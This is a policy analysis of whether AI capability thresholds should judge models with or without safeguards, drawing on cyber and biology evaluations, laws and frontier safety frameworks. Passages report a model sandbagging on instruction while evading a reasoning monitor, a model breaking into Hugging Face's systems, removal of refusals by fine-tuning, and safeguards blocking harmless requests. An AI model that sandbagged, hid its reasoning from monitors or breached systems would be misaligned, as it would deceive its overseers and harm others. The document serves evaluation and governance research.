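California's Senate Bill 53 places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and how it applies mitigations based on the results. Each must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a developer's failure to follow its framework.

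None of this specifies the elicitation state in which a model must be tested. A developer could comply with the law by testing either a model without safeguards or the finished product against its thresholds. OpenAI and xAI, for example, have very different rules on this.

Senate Bill 53 does require developers to follow their published frameworks, so a developer that committed to testing without refusals would break state law by skipping the test. This gives developers a reason to make vague commitments. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that presented the public product's score as the limit of the model's ability might violate that prohibition even if its framework did not specify which version to test.

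METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on Senate Bill 53. That makes sense, because the Code gives much more guidance on how to run a test.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, came closer to naming the test conditions. It would have required large developers to describe how they tested whether a model could become more dangerous if someone modified it, ran it with more computing power or combined it with other software. Those conditions correspond closely to fine-tuning, test-time compute and scaffolding.

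Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it close to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to describe their own approach to thresholds. The earlier wording would also have required only a description of the tests, but it would have made it harder for developers to ignore fine-tuning or scaffolds.

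### The US order of June 2, 2026

The federal government has taken a different route, which concerns only cyber capabilities. President Trump's June 2 order, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and also requires them to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

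The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more broadly. Under the order, a narrower release to "trusted partners" would follow that period. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, although on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

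The public terms that Levi and colleagues describe do not specify an elicitation state. The benchmark is supposed to assess "advanced cyber capabilities", which suggests testing what a model can do without its filters, but this is an inference. Because the process is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether a model that was not designated lacked the ability or refused some of the tasks.

The 30-day access period comes after the government designates a model, but someone has to run the benchmark before designation, and it is unclear who. If the developer runs it, the developer may also choose which version to test, unless non-public instructions specify the version.

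Keeping the tasks secret makes sense because developers could train their models on published ones and attackers might learn from them. Those reasons apply much less to the elicitation state. The government could disclose that it tests models without refusals and with a particular standard of scaffold, while revealing nothing about the tasks.

### Testing by CAISI and AISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US government's main contact with developers for testing AI models. Its May 2026 agreements with developers cover testing models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI can also test open-weight models without the developer's help, as it did with DeepSeek's in 2025.

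How fully a developer removes safeguards matters here, as it did with Mythos 5.1, because the developer might switch off its classifiers but leave the model's trained refusals in place. A CAISI result is therefore much more informative if it includes a refusal rate. CAISI's access to versions with reduced safeguards makes it plausible, but not certain, that the classified benchmark uses them too.

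The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests capability and safeguards separately. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes both kinds of test on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the capability test, the model completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. AISI evaluated OpenAI's protections against malicious cyber use in a separate exercise.

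The separation avoids the ambiguity of Microsoft's "low" rating and lets AISI test a new classifier without repeating the whole capability evaluation. Neither result gives the residual risk by itself, so someone still has to combine them with a judgment about who the attackers are.

In one set of cyber tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the developers' classifiers and gave models open internet access, to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. An ordinary attacker has internet access but cannot switch off a closed model's classifiers. The tests therefore combine a model version that has its safeguards removed with the tools an attacker would have, and AISI acknowledges that the public does not get models under those conditions.

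### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute's test of OpenAI's Astra models shows how much the conditions matter. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on attacks against a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

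The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The models started on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. They had to take control of the research section by recovering the scrambled form of its main administrator's password. AISI gave them no guidance beyond that objective.

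The table lists the main test conditions, drawn from Zorz's account of AISI's technical report and from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Condition | What it does to the meaning of the result |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Makes this a test of ability; the public product may perform very differently |
| No deliberately planted route in | Makes success stronger evidence, because the models had to find a route that AISI had not prepared |
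| Extra starting access from a router error | Leaves the initial break-in largely untested |
| No login credentials at the start | Means the models still had to gain administrator control themselves |
| Automated protection, but no security team and no human or AI response | Leaves open whether active defenders would have noticed and stopped the attack |
| Some Windows protections off, including Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets | May have made the attack easier, by an unknown amount |
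| Software updates from before September 2026 | May have left open flaws that later updates fixed |
| No internet access | Probably understates what an attacker could do with online information and tools |
| Small network with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Cuts both ways: fewer ways in, but less to navigate |
| One narrow goal | Leaves lasting access and real damage untested |
| No human help, with the scaffold and budget AISI chose | Makes the result a lower bound, since a person, a better scaffold or more money could improve it |
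| Median cost of $168 per GPT-6.2 Astra run | Shows that repeating the attack is cheap for someone who already has this version |

The setup error changes the result most. Zorz quotes AISI's explanation that the models could fake connections from inside the network and use them to reach protected services without first compromising the computers facing the outside world. AISI therefore treats the test as one of assumed compromise, in which the attacker already has a foothold. The 12 successes are weak evidence of whether Astra could get through a company's outer defences, but much better evidence of what might happen after an employee opens a malicious attachment.

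GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Most people could afford $168, but that figure excludes whatever an attacker would have to spend on defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. A well-staffed security team might detect an intruder in 15 hours, though the test provides no evidence either way.

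Twelve successes in twelve runs are also compatible with a success rate somewhat below 100%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of twelve straight successes is *p*¹², which is below 5% when *p* is less than about 0.78. The result therefore suggests a success rate of at least about 78% under these conditions. It also shows that any refusals left after AISI disabled the cyber safeguards did not prevent success.

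GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret because, as AISI notes, the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) or different prompting. The failures are consistent with OpenAI's earlier rating of Sol as High rather than Critical, but they do not prove that the model lacked the ability.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version of the model from November 10 to 13. Those four days are far fewer than the 20 business days that the EU Code gives as the minimum appropriate period for most evaluations. The short period matters little here because the model succeeded every time. If it had failed, four days of testing would have been weak evidence that it fell below a threshold.

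OpenAI published its own Critical rating for the model on November 17, and AISI concluded that its results supported that rating. The relevant part of OpenAI's definition describes a novel attack on a hardened target, carried out from start to finish. The evidence for novelty is good, because AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The target was hardened, although some protections were missing and nobody was defending it.

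The evidence for "from start to finish" is weaker, because the router error let the models skip part of the attack. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start with a foothold inside it.

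## The case for judging the model as it is deployed

People who think regulators should judge the deployed version base their case on how misuse happens. A criminal who signs up for a commercial AI service faces the model's refusals and classifiers, and the company can close the account. If those measures work, a high score from a version used only inside a laboratory exaggerates the danger to the public.

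The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader version of this point in *AI safety is not a model property*, published on AI Snake Oil in March 2024. They argued that it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying how and where people will use it. For example, a phishing email may be an ordinary email that links to a malicious page. A model asked to write the email doesn't see the page, so it could reliably avoid helping only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences elsewhere, such as in email scanners. They also see an advantage in closed models, because a provider can review hundreds of queries from one account and spot misuse that no single query would reveal. A test of the model alone doesn't measure the effect of email scanners or this kind of monitoring.

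### Credit for safeguards and the cost of restrictions

Safeguards cost developers money and reduce customers' goodwill. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said that this policy had hurt it with customers and that many users found the safeguards too broad. If the law treats a developer the same with or without such measures, the developer has less reason to adopt them.

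Something similar happened to OpenAI the same month. Some versions of its GPT-5.6 models had safeguards against dangerous biological, chemical and cyber requests, and others had those safeguards relaxed. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, only organisations the US government had approved could use either kind. OpenAI complied with the government's request but said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and others.

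Defenders have made the same complaint. AI Village, a group that has run public exercises in attacking AI models, points out that inspecting code for flaws is as useful for repair as for attack. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) says that attackers are exploiting newly reported flaws faster and faster, and that independent and open-source developers rely on AI coding agents to keep up. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions on Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The government accepts that capable models can help defenders. President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Yet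 the order defines those models by their cyber capabilities alone, with no mention of safeguards.

The proportionate response to a small hole in a safeguard is to fix it, and to withdraw the product only if that fails. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether officials had told the developer the factual basis for their concern, and whether they had given it a chance to remedy the problem before they acted.

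Filters block defenders too, which weakens the argument from defenders. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that when Fable 5 returned, it blocked more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. Under a rule based only on the public product's score, a filter that blocks many harmless requests can count as much as a precise one. The needs of defenders better support counting controls on access, which give a verified hospital a more capable version than an anonymous user gets.

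### Who holds the view

Hardly anyone fully holds the view that a model should be judged as it is deployed. The nearest example was xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which set a 1-in-20 limit on answers to restricted queries. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 critique of an earlier text with the same limit, called the company's thresholds "near-meaningless" and said that meeting them was little evidence of safety. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, no longer includes the limit. The company now decides whether to proceed by judging residual risk, with a safety margin.

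Meta used to test a version suited to the planned release. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, testers now typically use a model "before safety mitigations have been applied". Executives assign the risk threshold based on those tests, and Meta considers safeguards when it decides on deployment.

Anthropic and AI Village partly hold this view. Anthropic argues that Fable's safeguards reduce its risk to roughly that of models already on the market, and that one narrow jailbreak does not justify a recall. It also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process. AI Village argues that no regulator could consistently demand perfect resistance to jailbreaks, but concedes that guardrails offer only limited protection in the long term.

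Narayanan and Kapoor only partly support this case. They think attackers can easily get around refusals, and they want independent red teams (people who attack a system to test it) to find out what the best attackers could do with the latest models, so that society has time to prepare. Testing a model with every safeguard on would provide little of that warning. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, takes the middle position that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

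### Whether a duty applies and whether release is allowed

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating two decisions, whether a developer may release a model and whether the developer has any duty at all. Someone can want the first to depend on safeguards without wanting the second to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that conventional risk management separates the two by distinguishing inherent risk, the level before mitigations, from residual risk, the level after them.

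The table applies three possible rules to the invented model from earlier, with the threshold at 50%. The model scored 4% as deployed, 31% when jailbroken, and 53% with no safeguards and a good scaffold.

| Rule | Score that triggers the duty | Score that decides release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployed version decides both | 4% | 4% | No duty, free release |
| Ability decides both | 53% | 53% | Restricted, however good the safeguards |
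| Ability decides the duty, safeguards decide release | 53% | 4% and 31% | Duty applies; release depends on residual risk |

The complaint that thresholds give no credit for safeguards is strong if capability decides both whether a developer has extra duties and whether it can release the model, which is roughly how the GPT-5.6 preview worked. The complaint is much weaker if safeguards decide release, because the developer still has to pay for testing, reports and security but can earn the right to sell the model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows this pattern. Once a model reaches a threshold, its developer can no longer justify release by arguing that the model is incapable of serious harm, and has to add safeguards.

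### The circularity objection

Suppose a law requires safeguards on any model that scores 50% or more as deployed. A model scores 53% without safeguards, so its developer adds them and the score falls to about 5%. The law no longer applies, so the developer may switch the safeguards off, but then the law applies again.

Few companies would go through this loop deliberately. The more realistic problem is that the requirements attached to the duty would lapse too. A developer with effective filters would not have to tell the regulator how it had tested them, so the regulator would know least about the models that relied most on safeguards to be safe.

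The best reply to the charge of circularity is to replace the trigger with a rule that applies to every company. A speed limit is not circular, because it applies to every driver, including those already driving slowly. A regulator could likewise forbid any company to offer a product that gives more than a certain amount of dangerous help. xAI's 1-in-20 limit was a voluntary rule of this kind.

That fixes the logic, but the regulator still has to decide how thoroughly to test each product. Suppose two products both score 4%, but one contains a model that could never do better and the other contains a model that would score 53% without its filters. A week of attempted jailbreaks would be wasted on the weaker model and probably too short for the stronger one. Someone has to test both models without safeguards to find out which is which, and a regulator that has those results might as well use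 them to decide which obligations each developer has.

Developers could also pair each level of dangerous ability with the strength of safeguards it requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI only 25% on this point, because the company does not explain beforehand why its required safeguards would keep the risk tolerable. The evidence developers publish about their safeguards also varies a lot. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post, found decent evidence from OpenAI and especially Anthropic, but almost no information in Google DeepMind's report. A rule that relied on the deployed version would need much better evidence from every company.

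### Safeguards that change after the test

A company can loosen a filter in an afternoon without retraining the model. The invented model could go from 4% to 44% this way, on the same basic scaffold, and a regulator that reviewed only new models would miss the change. Safeguards can also weaken when the company does nothing, because users find new jailbreaks.

Advocates can answer that approval should last only as long as the safeguards do. Some developers already plan for reassessment. xAI lists events that may prompt new tests, including a serious incident or a new use that materially increases risk. Meta promises to update its published report promptly if, for instance, it moves a model from closed to open release. Safeguards can also become stricter, as the filters on Fable 5 did, and a rule that tracked the current product would give the developer credit for the change.

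A regulator can usually test the deployed version without the developer's help. Officials could buy an account and send the same requests every week, and they would probably notice if a filter disappeared. They would be much less likely to notice if the company cut back its monitoring team or became careless about whom it approved for special access.

None of this helps with open-weight models, because the developer cannot restore a safeguard on copies that people have already downloaded. Users can then obtain whatever a competent person can make from the download, so testers would have to remove the model's refusals to assess the deployed version accurately.

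### Stolen weights and use by staff

Safeguards on a public product affect only some of the ways in which a model can cause harm. Roughly:

total risk = risk through the product + (chance of theft × risk from a stolen copy) + risk from internal use

Filters and account bans reduce the risk from people who use the model through the product. But someone who steals the model can run it without them, and the developer's staff may have a version that never had them.

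The risks from stolen weights and from internal use are not negligible. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) reported that experts believed determined state actors could steal the weights of leading models. They also argued that training a powerful model and using it internally could be catastrophic if the model escaped its developer's control, in which case a check before release would come too late. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so before any customer could use it.

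A good reply to the concern about internal use is to treat it as another deployment and judge the model with whatever safeguards staff actually face. A model that employees run without refusals or monitoring would then get no credit for the filters on the public product. Meta already says it will regularly assess catastrophic risk from internal use and give authorities summaries where appropriate.

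Theft of the model's weights is a harder problem for this position. Advocates can answer that it calls for a separate duty to protect the weights, and that a laboratory's poor security is no reason to keep a product with good safeguards from its customers. That seems right, but the weights need more protection the more a thief could do with them, so the security duty has to depend on what the model can do without safeguards. Advocates can concede this without giving up much, because a duty to protect the weights does not restrict who may use the product.

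### Cars, encryption and pathogens

Regulators crash-test cars with their protective features working, so a car's rating includes the protection its airbags and structure provide. US rules do include a crash with unbelted dummies, because some people don't wear seat belts. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes assessing a system in its context of use as normal in safety engineering, where engineers assess a self-driving vehicle for particular road layouts and speed limits.

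The comparison with cars works well for accidents and for narrow products, such as a chatbot that only handles refunds. It works less well for misuse, because attackers try to make a model's safeguards fail, while drivers want their airbags to work. A general-purpose model also has no fixed set of uses comparable to the roads a car drives on. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, rejects the comparison altogether and argues that many policy proposals ignore the realities of creating powerful AI safely.

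With encryption, the US government classified the technology itself. The legal scholar Peter Swire told Scientific American that the restrictions on Fable resembled US rules from the early 1990s, which treated encryption products as munitions and tightly limited their export. The Clinton administration loosened many of those controls later in the decade. The precedent supports the worry about defenders, since encryption mainly protects people. It is less relevant to safeguards, because an encryption program has nothing like a refusal for the government to consider.

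The regulation of dangerous pathogens is a closer analogy. A US laboratory generally has to register before it may hold a pathogen on the government's Select Agents list, and excellent containment does not exempt it. Officials consider containment later, when they decide whether the laboratory may do the work. They can exempt a weakened strain, but the exemption ends if someone restores its virulence. A model's refusals and filters resemble containment. A model that never learned the dangerous material would be the equivalent of a weakened strain, and it could lose its exemption if someone fine-tuned it on that material.

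This comparison supports letting a model's ability trigger the duty and basing the release decision on its safeguards, but it has limits. Officials can list a pathogen by name, whereas a model's ability has to be measured, and the result depends on the testers. The government also vets each person who handles a listed pathogen, which is practical for laboratory staff and perhaps for the organisations that apply to use Mythos, but hardly for the hundreds of millions of people who use a general product.

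## The case for judging the model with its safeguards removed

A capability threshold is supposed to detect what a model can do, but a refusal shows only that the model didn't do something for a particular user under particular settings. People who want regulators to judge the version without safeguards begin their argument with this difference.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with default safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations that an attacker could use a software flaw), while GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4%. With Daybreak Blue, the access that OpenAI gives vetted defenders, Sol completed 90% and Astra 92%. Anyone who tested only the default product would have concluded that Astra was less capable at hacking. Yet OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows that Astra scored 39.0% on a set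 of recently disclosed browser flaws, while Sol scored 5.5%.

Under a threshold based on the default product, Astra would therefore have appeared to lose capability. OpenAI had trained it to refuse more, which hid a large gain in skill. That gain still matters to anyone who steals the weights, uses the model inside the company or finds a good jailbreak.

Whether Astra passed one of OpenAI's biology tests depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. OpenAI uses four biology tests as indicators of its High threshold. One has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly (63.3%), but its score rose to 54 (90%) when OpenAI counted refusals and partial answers as successes. With this adjustment, Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of the four tests instead of two.

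If a model answers *c* of *n* questions correctly and refuses *r* of them, its real ability should lie somewhere in this range:

*c*/*n* ≤ ability ≤ (*c* + *r*)/*n*

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's biological abilities for OpenAI, leaves refused questions out instead, which gives *c*/(*n* − *r*). On OpenAI's 60 questions that would be 38 out of 44, or 86%. The adjustments work fairly well when refusals are rare. But a model that refused everything would have a range of 0% to 100%, and better refusal training moves every model closer to that. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's adjusted scores mostly to safety training. Once refusals become too common, testers need a version that answers the questions.

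### The two-step rule

Most people who favour testing without safeguards do not want the result to decide whether a company may sell the model. They would keep the two decisions separate, which gives a rule with two steps:

1. A duty applies if *A* ≥ *T*, where *A* is the model's ability without safeguards and *T* is the capability threshold.
2. Release is allowed if *R* ≤ *L*, where *R* is the residual risk with safeguards in place and *L* is the most risk that anyone should accept.

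Safeguards can lower *R* but not *A*. Greater ability makes the second step harder to pass, because a filter that fails once in a thousand requests is a much bigger problem on a model that can design a novel attack.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and now Meta broadly follow this pattern. In response to the evidence on safeguards, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or different terms of release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

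Developers usually define *T* in some detail. They say much less about *L*.

### Building a version without safeguards

The quickest method is to switch off the classifiers. These are separate programs, so the test can still use the exact weights that the company plans to release. The model can still refuse requests as it was trained to, though. SecureBio tested Astra with OpenAI's production classifiers off and still had to correct some scores for refusals.

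A developer can also leave out the refusal training by taking the same pretrained model and training it to follow instructions and solve problems, without the examples and rewards that teach it to refuse requests. Sometimes the developer can use a snapshot from before the refusal training instead. The third method is to train the finished model further to comply with requests, which is also how people remove refusals from open-weight models.

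Testing a version from before the safeguards is simple if developers train refusals last, but often they don't. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues point out that developers may train a model for helpfulness and refusals together, in which case a version from before the safeguards never existed. One round of reinforcement learning might reward a model for fixing code, explaining chemistry and declining to help with a nerve agent, and every update would change the same weights. An early snapshot would then lack some of the skill as well as some of the refusals. OpenAI describes alignment work on Astra that began with interventions in pretraining and continued through reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say what Astra "before safeguards" would mean.

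The developer then has to build a substitute, which may be weaker than the release candidate. It may have missed later training, or the training that removed its refusals may have damaged something else. Astra's biology results went both ways:

| Test | Release model | Helpful-only variant | Indicative Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
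| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The differences are small and might be noise, and neither version came near a threshold. But a company that tested only the variant would have understated Astra's score on the first test. A sensible practice is to test both versions and use the better result, as OpenAI did on the protein test.

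A version that never refuses can also underperform in ways that are harder to detect. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of its sandbagged answers, but nearly all of Sol's. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment isn't evidence that it sandbagged in its real tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag, and removing refusals would not solve that problem.

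### Reporting results before and after mitigation

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that developers should test models with and without mitigations (refusal training and filters) and disclose both sets of results. They reviewed what six developers had published about models that mostly came out in 2024.

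| Developer and model | Tests before mitigation | Tests after mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on a "low-refusal" version it did not define | None reported |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None listed | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear for weapons; cyber tests "without guardrails" still met refusals | Unclear for weapons |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | None reported | Brief |
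| DeepSeek, V3 | None reported | None reported |

Google's omission mattered because its cloud service let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restrictions on the training data. Customers could easily remove the refusals, but Google published results only for a model that still had them. Meta published only one sentence about its weapons tests, in which it reported finding no meaningful help to malicious actors.

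Bowen and colleagues tested four models on chemistry to show why one number is not enough. They estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice questions mild enough for the models to answer. To measure compliance, they rewrote the questions as open-ended requests and kept 39 that a filter had marked unsafe.

GPT-4o and o1 had similar ability, with accuracy of 70–75%, so ability scores alone would not distinguish them. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and o1 with 10–15%. If 60% accuracy is too dangerous, GPT-4o needs better safeguards before any release. OpenAI could perhaps offer o1 through a controlled service, but should not let people download it.

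Judging models by compliance alone would also be misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored only 55% and 45% on ability. By the same 60% standard, they might have been safe even as open-weight models, because removing their refusals would have exposed less dangerous knowledge.

These results are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement, because with 39 requests, a compliance rate of 10–15% means only four to six answers. The paper also shows that raising the acceptable score from 60% to 80% would make all four models suitable for release, so the choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of version. Even then, GPT-4o's high compliance would be a warning, because a more capable successor might have the same weak safeguards.

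One objection to Bowen and colleagues' proposal is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, either that the model can't do anything dangerous or that it reliably refuses to. They answer that test results should also help people plan for stronger models and for safeguards that fail. This answer is only partly convincing about release, because one sound argument can be enough. It is more convincing about the regulatory duty, because if a developer relies on refusals, a regulator needs to know that before they fail.

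Practice has improved since that review. The EU's code of practice now requires the comparison, and OpenAI published results for Astra both with and without safeguards.

### Which Astra reached the Critical threshold

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical, and the case follows the two-step rule closely. OpenAI gave its first warning on August 7, 2026, confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model on September 3.

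The definition of Critical in OpenAI's framework refers to a "tool-augmented model", so the model should be tested with tools rather than as a bare chatbot. OpenAI ran the main cyber benchmarks and the expert-led tests without production safeguards. The table gives the main results.

| Test | What the model had | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | Source code, a description of the flaw and its fix; five attempts | 100% | 78.5% |
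| Internal ExploitBench: 20 V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff | A newer set of the same kind | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym: 869 known flaws in various software | Source code and a way to trigger each flaw; no internet | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| FrontierCyber, run by the security company Irregular | No public internet | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system | Source code, web access, debugging tools and up to 64 subagents | Working attacks on both | Not reported |

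The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Astra's training data probably included some of the older flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different one and used that to take control. OpenAI built the newer set to avoid this problem. On that set, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws.

The expert-led tests are closest to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI ran Astra in Codex, its standard coding scaffold, at the highest reasoning effort. The experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it turned an ordinary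 user's access into full control within 12 hours.

Having the source code is an advantage, but probably not a decisive one, because many attackers can get the code of open-source software and Astra also worked well without it. Astra solved 99.2% of tasks within four attempts on a test of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form.

It is less clear whether OpenAI tested a version with almost no refusals, as its framework requires. The launch announcement describes the benchmark runs as "without production safeguards", but the chart OpenAI published on September 1 showed Astra with Daybreak Blue access, which may not be the same thing. Daybreak Blue lifts many restrictions, yet Astra with this access fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber tasks. The system card reports a helpful-only variant for biology but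 mentions none for the cyber tests.

The gap hardly matters for this rating, because a model that crosses a threshold with some refusals left would also cross it with none. If Astra had fallen just short, the same gap would have been a serious problem, since nobody outside OpenAI could have told whether the model was unable to do the tasks or had refused them.

Some of the evidence counts against the rating. In Irregular's tests, Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's experts reported success against one browser and one operating system. Irregular's tests had no public internet access, which may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, so applying it on the basis of two targets still took judgement, although AISI's later network test supported the rating.

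OpenAI released a different configuration, which would help with secure code review and patching but refuse to write proof-of-concept exploits. It went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach all paying ChatGPT users within days. OpenAI added monitoring that can stop a task when the model appears to be acting without authorisation, and stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky. Its leadership judged these measures sufficient based on an internal report, only a summary of which is public.

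### Whether the rule overstates the danger

Critics can reply that almost nobody will ever use the version of Astra rated Critical. The default product completes about 1 in 40 requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, so anyone who read the rating as a forecast of harm would be badly misled.

This is a good reason not to base release on ability alone. It is a weaker objection to the trigger, which is meant to identify models that would be dangerous if their safeguards failed, not to estimate harm to the public. The duties that follow should suit such a model, like securing its weights and testing its filters thoroughly.

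The objection is stronger when the model's ability is uncertain and the duty is burdensome. Counting every refusal as a correct answer can put a model over a threshold that its actual ability would not reach. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and it acknowledges that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. Meanwhile, the resulting safeguards block some of users' harmless requests. In SecureBio's tests, Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also blocked 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%.

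Testing without safeguards also creates some danger. Bowen and colleagues accept that building a helpful-only model outside the normal training process gives a company another dangerous set of weights to protect. They think strict access controls can handle this, though the Hugging Face breach came from the model itself.

### A threshold that ends in release

The other main objection is that the rule changes little. OpenAI found that a model had reached the highest level of danger in its framework, and was selling the model 27 days after first raising that possibility.

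The rating did have consequences. A significant number of tasks were still on hold on August 18 because they did not meet the stricter security rules. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first.

The threshold didn't cause all of the slowdown, though. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and might have done so without any framework. On August 28, four days before it confirmed the Critical rating, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back.

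The framework's text appears stricter than what OpenAI did. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. In August it paused the work on Astra that failed its new requirements and let the rest continue. OpenAI could argue that those requirements were the missing standard. But it wrote them after the model existed, and the April 2025 framework still has no Critical standard that an outsider could check them against.

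The vagueness of *L* matters here. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" would fit any level of dangerous capability.

Two companies can also apply a similar rule and disagree about how much to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI described its pauses, Anthropic had said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause and said pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts last.

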